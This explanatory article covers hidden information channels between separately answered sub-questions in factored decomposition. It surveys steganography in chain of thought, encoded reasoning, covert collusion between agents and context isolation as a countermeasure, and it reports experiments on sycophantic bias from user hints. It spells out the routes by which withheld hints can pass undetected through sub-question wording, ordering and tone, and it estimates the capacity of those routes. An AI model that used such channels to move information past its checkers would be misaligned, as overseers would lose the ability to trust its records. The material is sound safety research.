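# Hidden information channels between sub-answers, and context isolation as a countermeasure

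## What are separately answered sub-questions, and what could go wrong with them?

In question decomposition, a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) splits a hard question into easier ones, answers those, and combines the results into a final answer. Researchers use the method partly because it can improve the answers. It also appeals to people who work on AI safety, because someone who has to vouch for the final answer can check the sub-answers, which is often easier than checking the whole.

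The work divides into three roles. A decomposer reads the original question, called the parent question, and writes the sub-questions. A sub-answerer answers one sub-question. A recomposer combines the sub-answers into an answer to the parent question. One model may fill all three roles.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) gives a small example. The model must answer Yes or No to the parent question, "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The decomposer writes one sub-question about when The Shins formed and another about when Paramore formed. The sub-answers are 1996 and 2004, so the recomposer answers Yes.

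A user might wrongly think the answer is No and say so next to the question, adding that he is curious to hear the model's view. (Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a hint in nearly these words to the questions they gave their model.) The hint contains no evidence about either band, so it should not change either date or the answer.

Whether it does depends on the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an output: the instructions, the question, and whatever it has written so far. If the model works through the band question in a single context, writing out its steps before it answers (a chain of thought), the user's hint is still in that context when the model writes down a date for Paramore. With context isolation, the system instead opens a fresh context containing only "When was the band Paramore formed?" and some general instructions. That context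 doesn't include the hint, any mention of The Shins, or any sign that someone is comparing two bands. Factored decomposition means splitting a question and answering each part in an isolated context, passing on earlier sub-answers only where a later sub-question needs them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues print the band example twice, once with the sub-answers written in a single context and once with each written in its own. The sub-questions and dates are identical in both. From the transcript alone, a reader could not tell in which version the model could see the parent question while writing the sub-answers, without knowing how the system was built.

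### Factored cognition and HCH

The idea that hard thinking can be broken down into small, mostly independent sub-tasks is called the factored cognition hypothesis. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented it in 2018. He worked at Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to help people deliberate. *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, describes the contributors as individual agents "who don't know the big picture".

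Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could answer questions that require looking up facts, doing sums and weighing a few considerations. You could not answer a question from a field of physics you had never heard of, because you would not have time to learn the field. Ought then imagines that during those 15 minutes you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own time, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy also gets 100 copies, there are 10,000 helpers at the second level, and further levels can be added in the same way. Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach, and leaves the question open.

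For this to work, each sub-question has to be self-contained, meaning that someone who has never seen the whole problem can answer it. For example, a helper should be able to solve one piece of a hard physics problem without knowing that physics is involved. "When was the band Paramore formed?" is self-contained, but "When were they formed?" is not, because nobody in a fresh context knows who "they" are. The band question splits neatly because it consists of two lookups and a comparison, so it is not evidence that harder questions split as neatly.

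Paul Christiano, whose approach to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) Ought's project was meant to serve, had already described an extreme version in 2016. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would reply if he had the machine to consult. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano also defined versions that could be built. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a system trained by reward outputs whatever a person would rate most highly after consulting the system. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise stand-in he had for a person's considered judgment, but he granted that it had many problems and did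 not know whether the buildable versions would stay true to that judgment. The difference between these two versions matters for hidden information because the predictor's sub-answers imitate a person, whereas the reward-trained system's sub-answers are whatever earns a high rating, and it is not obvious that plain, open statements will always earn it.

### Why separate answers appeal to an overseer

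Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise outcome-based systems from end to end and judge them by the final result. Process-based systems are built from steps that people can understand, and each step is supervised directly. Sub-questions belong at the process-based end. An overseer who doubts the answer Yes can look up two dates. Each lookup takes a minute, and the person who checks Paramore needs to know nothing about The Shins. Dividing the work this way saves little effort when the question is about two bands, but it may be the only check available when no single person could check the whole question.

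Isolation, unlike short steps alone, should keep a sub-answer from depending on anything the sub-answerer was not shown. If the user's hint never entered the context in which the model wrote "2004", the model cannot have bent that date to please him. The overseer can rely on this because of how the system is built, without having to judge the model's honesty. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave much the same reason for expecting factored decomposition to help. A biasing feature in the parent question should have less influence on the sub-answers, they argued, "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". The recomposer sees the parent question again and may still side with the user, but the record would then contain 1996, 2004 and the answer No, and anyone comparing the two dates would notice that the answer does not follow from them.

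All of this assumes that a sub-question or sub-answer conveys only what a reader finds in it. An overseer who reads "Paramore was formed in 2004" and confirms the date has established only that the sentence is true. The model could have stated the same fact in a dozen other ways, and the overseer doesn't know why it produced this wording. The overseer therefore can't conclude that the recomposer received only that fact.

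That freedom can allow a hidden channel, a route by which withheld information affects a later output without being visible to the checker. For this to happen, the text has to vary with the withheld information in a way the checker overlooks, and a later step has to respond to the variation. If no later step responds, the variation doesn't affect the final answer, though an outsider might still learn something from the wording. If later steps are sensitive to wording but the wording doesn't depend on the hint, the result is noise. In the band example, the hint is a single bit, Yes or No, so even a very narrow channel could pass on all of it.

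### The first statement of the worry

Alex Ray (2022) proposed that a system reasoning in several stages might improve its performance by putting information into its text that people cannot see. The proposal appeared in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites for AI safety. Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent-looking, such as a photograph, so that an interceptor does not suspect there is a message. Ray used "chain of thought" more broadly than is now usual, for any arrangement that feeds a system's outputs back in as inputs, which includes one with a decomposer, sub-answerers and a recomposer.

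"I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" have roughly the same content, and a writer can also vary word order, punctuation and sentence structure without changing the apparent meaning. Ray called this freedom the "null space" of natural language. One commenter objected that such variants are not really equivalent for people, who pick up mood and personality from them, so there is less room to hide information than it seems. That is a fair point about attentive readers, but an overseer who is checking a date probably won't pay attention to mood.

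Ray also said that the phenomenon does not require a system to be deceptive or to have any idea what its readers know. Training could favour texts that happen to carry useful information.

In a comment under Ray's post, the user Vaniver applied the idea to sub-questions. One of Vaniver's examples was a model that takes notes on a passage and then has to answer questions about it using only those notes. Vaniver expected that the model would probably tend to put extra information into the null space of its notes. Another example was HCH-style systems, where the model "might want to embed the original question into subquestions", possibly by steganography, and so undo some of the benefits people hoped to get from the scheme.

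In the example of the two bands, suppose the sub-question about Paramore looks ordinary, but its wording lets the sub-answerer infer the parent question and the user's hint, and therefore that an early date for Paramore would prove the user right. The overseer still assumes the sub-answerer lacked this information, and so trusts the date too much. A lookup would catch a false date, but many sub-questions ask for a judgment that nobody can look up, such as how reliable a source is. Those answers are valuable mostly because they are independent.

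Vaniver also didn't see why training would reward a model for hiding what it knows rather than stating it openly. A model that knows the answer on its first pass could just give it, and a model that knows a relevant fact could just state it. Ray disagreed, and who is right depends on how developers train the system.

### Six things that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use several overlapping terms, which the band example helps to separate. When the model works in one context and can see the hint, it writes that Paramore formed in 1995 and concludes No, without mentioning the user. This reasoning is unfaithful under the definition that Radhakrishnan and colleagues follow, by which reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The hint determined the answer, and the model made up the date to fit, which they call biased reasoning. They also describe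 ignored reasoning, where a model might write both dates correctly and still answer No. In both cases the written steps are a poor account of how the model reached its answer, but they don't have to contain a concealed message.

Leakage is information about a model's context that unintentionally shows in its output. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, point out that automated judges of privacy usually look for a secret stated, paraphrased or directly implied in the text. But a reply's length, formatting and style can also vary with the context. Suppose a decomposer has two equally good wordings for a sub-question, and uses the first 90% of the time when the user has hinted at No and 10% of the time when he has hinted at Yes. Someone who knows those rates, and who thought the two hints equally likely, can be 90% sure the hint was No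 after seeing the first wording once. If three sub-questions each use the wording that favors No, chosen independently at the same rates, the odds become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, even though each sub-question would look normal to a reader.

In steganographic messaging, the decomposer knows which answer the user favoured and marks it in the wording of an innocent-looking sub-question, and a later step reads the mark and acts on it. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, stress that the model in such messaging hides information it already has and does no computing in the hidden format.

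Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" to mean reasoning that people cannot read and that is not disguised as something innocent. A sub-answerer might fill half a page with seemingly meaningless words and then write "2004". The overseer cannot understand the half page but can see that it is there and reject the answer because of it. Usage varies. The forum post *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* applies the phrase to reasoning hidden inside a chain of thought, and counts it as one type of unfaithful reasoning. Schulz and colleagues note that other researchers have used "steganographic" for illegible text that is not disguised.

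Steganographic reasoning combines the disguise with the computation. Schulz and colleagues define it as using a scratchpad to reason about one topic while the text appears to reason about another. Comparing two dates is too simple to need a scratchpad, but a model might need one to find the oldest of thirty bands. It could write what looks like a paragraph about guitar tunings, encode the oldest band so far in the wording, and read that back before each new comparison. Unlike in messaging, where the model knows what it is hiding before it begins, here it needs the disguised text to reach the answer.

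Two copies of a model can agree without any channel between them because they share the same priors. Suppose two copies, each in its own context and unable to see the other's answer, both wrongly say that Paramore formed in 2005, the year of the band's first album. They have the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so they are liable to make the same mistake. An overseer would be wrong to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Copies might also agree on a question that has no correct answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points. People who win a prize only if their choices match, and who cannot talk to each other, tend to pick the option that stands out. For example, two people who must name the same side of a coin will probably both say heads. Similarly, two copies of a model asked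 which of two conflicting band biographies to trust might choose the same one just because it stands out.

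## By what routes can information pass between separately answered sub-questions?

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' version of factored decomposition, the decomposer reads the parent question and writes a first list of sub-questions, some of which contain a placeholder for an answer that doesn't exist yet. The system sends each sub-question that has no placeholder to a sub-answerer in a fresh context and returns the sub-answers to the decomposer. The decomposer then copies, deletes or edits the sub-questions still on its list, filling in placeholders where it can. This repeats until the decomposer outputs a stop signal. The recomposer then receives the parent question and every sub-question with its sub-answer.

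If the user puts a hint next to the parent question, the decomposer and the recomposer see it, but the sub-answerers do not. From the second round on, the decomposer sees the earlier sub-answers along with the hint. This leaves several ways for the hint to reach a sub-answer or for a sub-answer to carry more than its stated content.

| Route | Who could pick up the information | Does context isolation cut it? |
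|---|---|---|
| Shared context | Sub-answerer | Yes |
| Wording of a sub-question | Sub-answerer | No |
| Guessing the parent question | Sub-answerer | No, though there is less to guess from |
| Choice, number and order of sub-questions | Mainly the recomposer | Only for the sub-answerer, which sees one sub-question |
| Sub-answers copied into later sub-questions | Later sub-answerers | No, the copying is deliberate |
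| Tone and emphasis of a sub-answer | Decomposer and recomposer | No, though the sub-answerer knows less |
| Shared files, memory or tools | Any step with access | Only if the system separates these too |

### From the decomposer to the sub-answerer

A fresh context closes the shared-context route completely, but information can still pass through the wording of the sub-question. Suppose the user has hinted that Paramore is older than The Shins. The sub-answerer doesn't see this hint, but the decomposer does, and it writes "How early was Paramore formed?" instead of "When was Paramore formed?" An overseer would probably treat these as the same question, since both ask for one date. But "how early" might lead the sub-answerer to give the year in which some of the members first played together, instead of the year in which the band took its name. If the user had hinted the opposite, the decomposer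 might have written "How recently was Paramore formed?" and received a later date.

This constructed example shows that information can pass this way, but it is not evidence that models pass it this way. The decomposer also need not intend to slant its questions. People who have just heard an opinion often ask slanted questions without noticing, and a model trained on their writing could do the same. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' condition that the sub-questions contain no biasing features can be hard to check. "Paramore was around by 1995, so when did it form?" plainly breaks the condition, but it is less clear whether "how early" does.

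A sub-answerer might also infer the parent question from a neutrally worded sub-question. A request for the year a band formed looks like part of a trivia question, perhaps a comparison, but that guess does little harm because it doesn't reveal which way the user leans. A sub-question such as "What is the strongest evidence that the inspectors ignored the cracks?" reveals much more, because it suggests both the accusation and the asker's side. Designers can't remove all such clues, since a sub-question must include enough detail to be answerable.

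Someone who sees several sub-questions can combine their clues to guess the parent question. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) treats the open queries of AI research agents as a privacy risk for a similar reason. Its scoring instructions count a claim about private facts as a leak even if the claim omits or blurs some details. The same standard makes sense for a sub-answerer, because even a rough guess at the parent question could lead it to slant its reply.

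The decomposer chooses which sub-questions to ask as well as how to phrase them. Suppose a sub-answer of 2004 contradicts the user's hint, and the decomposer then asks, "Did Paramore exist under another name before 2004?" The question is reasonable, but if the decomposer asks it only when the first date contradicts the hint, the record will contain extra searching for evidence that supports the hint and none for evidence against it. Similarly, a researcher who rechecks only unwelcome results will end up with too many welcome ones. Every sub-question in the record could be reasonable and every sub-answer accurate, so an overseer could detect the problem only by knowing what the decomposer would have asked if the hint had been different.

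### From the sub-answers to the rest of the system

Isolated sub-answerers never see the order or number of the sub-questions, but the recomposer sees both. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' design, the recomposer does not need these clues because it sees the hint directly. If a more cautious designer removed the hint before recomposition, the recomposer could still infer it from the order in which the two bands appear.

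Some sub-questions can't be asked until an earlier one has been answered. If the parent question concerns the age of Paramore's singer, the decomposer first asks who the singer is, then puts the name into a second sub-question about her date of birth. Copying only the name passes on little else, but copying a full sentence also passes on its adjectives, its caveats and any slant the first sub-answerer picked up. The second sub-answerer sees none of the earlier conversation, yet part of its input still comes from text shaped by the first sub-answerer's context.

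Tone can pass information in a similar way. "Paramore was formed in 2004" and "Paramore was not formed until 2004" give the same date, but the second makes the band sound late, which might influence a recomposer that is weighing judgments instead of comparing two numbers. Isolation does help here, because an isolated sub-answerer cannot use tone to pass on a hint it never received. It can still pass on the slant of a leading sub-question or reveal doubt about its own answer in its phrasing.

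Two sub-answerers with separate contexts might still save notes to the same folder, use the same long-term memory, or share a search tool that keeps a history. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that AI agents can hide a message in an open-ended range of messages, timings and tool actions. Separating tools requires its own mechanisms. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that stores some tool results in variables so that the planner, the component that decides which model and tool calls to make, doesn't see them. When the planner needs something from a variable, a second, quarantined model extracts it.

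### Confinement, prisoners and noninterference

Computer scientists faced these problems long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns, and who wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. The program might store the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file, or send it in a message. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. And it could encode data in the bill, which the owner must receive. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could reduce this last leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

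Shared folders and memory in an AI system correspond to Lampson's files. A sub-question corresponds to the bill, because the system has to deliver it and so cannot close the route by blocking it. Lampson's remedy was to have the customer determine the bill and let the service refuse the job. The same remedy in a decomposition system would require the overseer to write the sub-questions, or at least specify their form, which would give up some of the model's flexibility.

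Lampson also pointed out that a program that does its job badly produces wrong outputs as evidence, while a program that leaks generally leaves no sign. An overseer who checks sub-answers has much the same problem. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every leak in advance in any system of even moderate complexity.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two accomplices are held in separate cells. The warden agrees to carry messages between them if he can read everything, and he hopes to fool at least one of them with a forged message. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, so they must hide their plans in messages that the warden reads in full. Simmons called this kind of hidden route a subliminal channel.

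*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a minimal case in which two different encrypted texts decrypt to the same innocent message, so the sender's choice between them gives the receiver one extra bit. An inspector who decrypts either text would be convinced that it hides nothing, which is technically true. Simmons also showed that some digital signature schemes could carry as much information covertly as openly. His sender and receiver had agreed in advance what each choice meant, but a decomposer and a sub-answerer normally have no such agreement. Copies of one model may still respond to a phrase in similar ways without one, just as they may agree on an answer without exchanging any message.

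*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, a condition under which no information passes from one group of a machine's users to another. The first group does not interfere with the second if removing the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output the second group sees. In the band example, the equivalent test is to remove the user's hint and run the system again. If "How early was Paramore formed?" changes back to "When was Paramore formed?" and the date in the answer changes with it, the hint interfered with the sub-answer.

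Goguen and Meseguer distinguish complete isolation, in which nothing flows in or out of a group, from a policy that lets two groups communicate only through a named channel. Despite its name, context isolation is the second kind, with the sub-question as the named channel. Even a correct implementation would therefore let a leading sub-question through. Goguen and Meseguer also say that their approach doesn't cover someone who infers unauthorised information from authorised information, as a sub-answerer does when it guesses the parent question.

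### A formal definition

Noninterference is all or nothing, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) observes that most real systems can't achieve it, because they always leak something. It is therefore useful to have a measure of how much. Let W be the withheld fact, S the openly stated content of what passes between the steps, and Y a later output. There is a hidden channel if Y still depends on W when you hold S fixed. Conditional mutual information measures that dependence:

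I(W; Y | S) = H(W | S) − H(W | S, Y)

H(W | S) is your uncertainty about the withheld fact once you know the stated content, and H(W | S, Y) is your uncertainty once you have also seen the later output. The difference is how much you learn about the fact from the output beyond what you learned from the stated content. It is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so a hint that is equally likely to be Yes or No contains one bit.

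In the earlier leakage example, with rates of 90% and 10%, seeing the wording reduces a reader's uncertainty about the hint from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the wording carries about 0.53 bits. Three sub-questions worded independently at those rates together carry about 0.86 bits. If the wording is the sub-answerer's only source of information about the hint, its reply can't carry more than the wording did, and may well carry less. If it replies "2004" to both wordings, for example, its reply carries zero bits about the hint, so no hidden channel reaches the sub-answer even though the decomposer leaked.

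For a program without randomness, noninterference means that changing the secret input never changes the output if the public input stays the same. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) proves that this is equivalent to zero leakage under several measures, provided every combination of inputs has a nonzero probability. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even with identical inputs. For them, noninterference requires that changing the secret input never changes the probability of any output, which has to be tested statistically.

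Keeping S fixed matters because pooling across different values of S can hide a leak. Suppose a decomposer uses "formed" to mark a No hint in sub-questions about The Shins and a Yes hint in sub-questions about Paramore, and "founded" for the reverse. Pooling the sub-questions without recording the band would show no relation between word and hint, even though the word fully reveals the hint within each band. *NIFuzz* (2025), which presents a tool for estimating leaks in software, gives a less extreme example. A small program leaks 0.5 bits when the calculation accounts for the public input, but seems to leak only about 0.0013 bits when it doesn't.

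A person must decide what counts as stated content, S, in the formula. An overseer who notes only the date will count the difference between "how early" and "when" as hidden, while one who notes the exact wording will find less hidden information in the same text, or none. For this reason, guessing the parent question can fall outside the definition. If the sub-answerer guesses from the plain content of the sub-question, its reply depends only on S and the formula gives zero, even though an overseer who assumed that the sub-answerer knew nothing of the parent question would be mistaken.

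A text may also contain information that its readers cannot use. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) models a single text that can be both a legitimate source and a covert channel, and it counts only the information that a given set of readers can extract. A perfectly encrypted passage adds nothing for readers without the key. For a decomposition system, this is a reason to apply the formula to what later steps do as well as to the text they receive.

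The measure can mislead in two further ways. First, a recomposer that sees the hint may follow it directly, so the final answer can depend on the hint even if the sub-answers don't. To learn about the sub-answers, a tester has to measure them directly or hide the hint from the recomposer. Second, mutual information doesn't distinguish influence from correlation. Users who ask about obscure bands might be more likely to hint No, and sub-answers about obscure bands might be less accurate, so hints and errors would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Assigning the hints at random removes this problem. Feedback between steps, such as sub-answers returning to the decomposer, is harder to deal with. *Formal approaches to information hiding* recounts that Massey proposed a measure called directed information in 1990 because ordinary mutual information does not capture which way information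 flows when outputs feed back into inputs.

### How little capacity a hint needs

If a step can choose among N forms that the receiver can tell apart, it can pass on at most log₂ N bits. A yes/no hint takes 1 bit, and a user's preference among four options takes 2. Five sub-questions have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so their order can carry up to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Two natural wordings for each sub-question would allow 5 more bits. If the decomposer picks the five from eight sensible candidates, there are 56 possible selections, which can carry up to another 5.8 bits. The band question has only two sub-questions, but whether Paramore or The Shins comes first is enough to convey the hint.

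These figures are upper bounds, not evidence that a model uses a channel. They assume that the sender can vary the form freely and that the receiver knows what each variation means. A decomposer that always takes the bands in the order the parent question mentions them conveys no information through their order. If the fifth sub-question needs the answers to the other four, only 24 orders are possible, or about 4.6 bits.

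A sender that uses more of the capacity is also easier to catch. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* adopts the principle, from older work on hidden messages, that detection depends on how far the sender's behaviour departs from innocent behaviour, and that a sender can reduce that departure only by sending less. This helps an overseer who is worried about a long message much more than one who is worried about a single bit, which a sender could spread thinly over many sub-questions.

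In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that even a channel this narrow could do more than slight damage. He returns to Lampson's service program and its bill but supposes that the program and its owner are learned agents that can reason about what to send. An ordinary program doesn't reason about which part of a customer's record would be most damaging to leak, but a strategic agent could work out that the owner most wants to know whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and use its one bit to send that.

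His argument is theoretical, and he says a limit on leakage does limit harm if the sender is not strategic, if sender and receiver lack the common knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. An overseer can often meet the last condition when the harm would come from a long record, because cutting a channel from thousands of bits to ten removes most of the danger. But cutting the sub-questions' capacity from ten bits to two would not protect the dates in the band example, because the user's hint needs only one bit.

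## How is each sub-question isolated, and what has isolation been shown to do?

One worked example in the prompts of Radhakrishnan and colleagues asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time top scorer, without naming him. A decomposer could split this into three sub-questions: who the top scorer is, who is married to [answer 1], and what the maiden name of [answer 2] was. Only the first can be sent right away, so the system puts it in a fresh context and returns the answer to the decomposer, which writes the player's name into the second sub-question. The next sub-answerer therefore reads a question about who is married to a named man, with no mention of scoring records or maiden names.

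All three roles get general instructions and worked examples, but only the decomposer and the recomposer also see the parent question, its multiple-choice options and the user's remarks. Because a sub-answerer lacks this context, it can't make up for a mistake earlier in the chain. If the first sub-answer names the wrong player, the result will be wrong even if the other two sub-answers are accurate.

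To get the model to write self-contained sub-questions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started with a few simple examples and added more as they noticed failures, ending with 14. The model still sometimes wrote a sub-question that couldn't be answered without context, got nothing useful back, and asked it again. It also tended to go through the answer options one at a time, as the worked examples did, so an isolated context could easily contain one of the options even though it didn't contain the parent question.

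They also tested a version with sub-questions but no isolation, in which the model writes and answers each sub-question before writing the next, all in a single context that begins with the parent question. Comparing this version with ordinary chain of thought shows roughly how much effect splitting the question has, and comparing it with factored decomposition shows roughly what isolation adds.

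### The 2023 experiment

The experiment used one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model answered 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions require several facts (the experiment kept only those with yes/no answers), StrategyQA questions don't state the steps needed to answer them, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers things people often get wrong.

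| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an error in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint from the user | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy with the wrong hint (by subtraction) | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Splitting the questions barely lowered the score, while isolating the sub-questions lowered it by 3.8 points. Factored decomposition scored 3.4 to 5.3 points below chain of thought on every set. It still did better than the 79.7% the same model scored when it answered directly after seeing worked examples.

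For the second row of the table, the experimenters had the model put a mistake into one step of a finished piece of reasoning, rewrite everything after that step, and then give a final answer. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. By this test, the model relied on its sub-answers about three times as often as on its chain of thought. Factored decomposition also did better on a second test, which cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still reached the same answer, but the two single-context methods differed little.

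Even a 33.6% rate of changed answers is not very high. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for the factored samples, about half of the answers that should have changed did not. Either the model corrected the error in later steps, or the recomposer based its answer on something other than the record it was given.

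The hint was worded almost the same as the one in the band example and always favoured a wrong answer. The experimenters checked samples of the model's reasoning and found no mention of the hint. Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the three methods without the hint but the most accurate with it, so isolation reduced accuracy on clean questions but helped when the prompt was misleading.

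The benefit appeared with only one kind of misleading prompt, though. When the experimenters rearranged the worked examples so that the right option was always "A", none of the three methods' results changed by more than 3 points. The hint results for HotpotQA and StrategyQA may also be unusually large because those questions have only two options, so a model that abandons the right answer must choose the hinted one.

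### Why splitting without isolation did worst

Oddly, splitting a question in a single context made the model more vulnerable to the hint than an ordinary chain of thought did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note this result but don't explain it. The corruption test suggests a reason. In a single context, the model sees the hint while writing each sub-answer, so the hint can bias any of them, and the model then relies heavily on those sub-answers. A chain of thought may be just as biased, but the model ignores it more often, so the bias does less damage. If this is right, making a model follow its written reasoning more closely is only safe when nothing has biased that reasoning. Counting false sub-answers with and without the hint would test this explanation, but the experiment's results don't include these counts.

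Isolation removed most of the loss but left 9.2 points, presumably because the decomposer and the recomposer still read the hint. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, though a further run with the hint hidden from the recomposer would have helped to show this. The sampling method may also have contributed. The system drew five candidates for each output and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people like. If that model gave higher scores to replies that agreed with the user, it would have added to the losses under all three methods.

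Another of their tests shows how isolation can look more effective than it is. A user described himself and his opinions, then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language-technology research. A model that ignored the user's description should disagree with him about half the time. Factored decomposition disagreed in 14.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought and 5.2% for sub-questions in one context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a success. The model was openly trying to work out what the user would want to hear, and probably failed because it couldn't phrase the sub-questions well enough for an isolated sub-answerer to help. A better decomposer would have conveyed the information, so some of the protection that isolation gave in 2023 may have come from clumsy sub-questions and would shrink as models get better at writing them.

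None of these tests checks for hidden content in the sub-answers. The corruption test shows that the final answer depends on the text, but a reader might see only part of what it depends on. Suppose the sub-answer about Paramore carried the hint in its phrasing, and the recomposer responded to that. Replacing the sub-answer with an erroneous one would remove the phrasing along with the correct date. The final answer might then change, and the test would count this as a sign of faithful reasoning, so a hidden channel could raise the score.

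### Checking a draft with isolated questions

Isolation can also stop a model from repeating its own mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them, and then revise the draft. For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked about her alone.

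The experiments compared three ways of answering the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one context that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, it writes the questions in one context and answers them together in a second, which doesn't contain the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate context. The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta that wasn't trained to follow instructions and so relied on worked examples.

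| | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by job and birthplace (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies (FactScore) | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. F1 also accounts for correct items the model missed. FactScore automatically estimates the percentage of stated facts that are true.

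Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a model should not see its draft while checking it, and their results support this. Hiding the draft (the change from joint to two-step) raised precision by 0.07 on one set of lists and 0.06 on the other. Also withholding the other sub-answers (the change from two-step to factored) lowered precision by 0.04 on the first set and raised it by 0.01 on the second. The sets had only 56 and 55 test questions, so these last two differences could easily be chance. An overseer might still want the sub-answers kept apart, because agreement between two of them is weaker evidence if the model could see one while writing the other.

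Question wording also mattered. A yes/no question that asks whether Hillary Clinton was born in New York carries the draft's mistake into the fresh context, while an open question just asks where she was born. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, where the model could see the draft anyway, both gave 0.15. The difference is small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed in examples from ChatGPT that it tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true. This shows that a sub-question can undo some of the benefit of a fresh context, though the channel isn't hidden, since anyone can read the claim in the question.

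Accurate sub-answers are of limited use if the final step can ignore them. For biographies, an added step used separate calls to compare each fact in the draft with the answer to the corresponding checking question. FactScore rose by 7.7 points, from 63.7 to 71.4, compared with a 2.9-point gain from the joint to the factored version.

Much of the improvement on lists came from leaving names out. The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per list of people from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

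### Isolation on newer models

Both of these experiments used models from 2023. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt factored decomposition for three small recent models, two versions of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma 4. It used 100 questions from a set meant to bring out social stereotypes. In one question, two women are on a conference panel and one of them uses a wheelchair. The model must say which woman knew her material, but the text doesn't contain the answer.

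Their main measure is the correlation between how much each element of a question, such as the wheelchair, affects the answer and how often the explanations give it as a reason. They estimated the effect by changing one element at a time and seeing how far the answers shifted over 30 runs. A perfectly faithful model would score 1. Factored decomposition raised the score from 0.780 to 0.825 on the smaller Qwen model, from 0.733 to 0.781 on the larger one, and from 0.622 to 0.717 on Gemma, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Results on a second measure, how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question, improved slightly on both Qwen models and got worse on Gemma. Together, these findings are at best weak support for the 2023 result.

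For the larger Qwen model, Luo and colleagues also counted hidden influences, meaning elements that affected the answer far more than the model's explanations indicated. They found 12 without any intervention, and factored decomposition did not reduce that number. They point out that the decomposer still reads the full question when it chooses the sub-questions. Their own method reduced the number to 6. It asks the model for an answer and an explanation, has a second model delete everything from the question that the first model didn't credit in its explanation, and gives the shortened question to the first model in a new context. In effect, this withholds the suspect material from every role. The method depends on the second model deleting the right things, and it did not lower the count for the smaller Qwen model, which credited different elements in its explanations from one run to the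 next.

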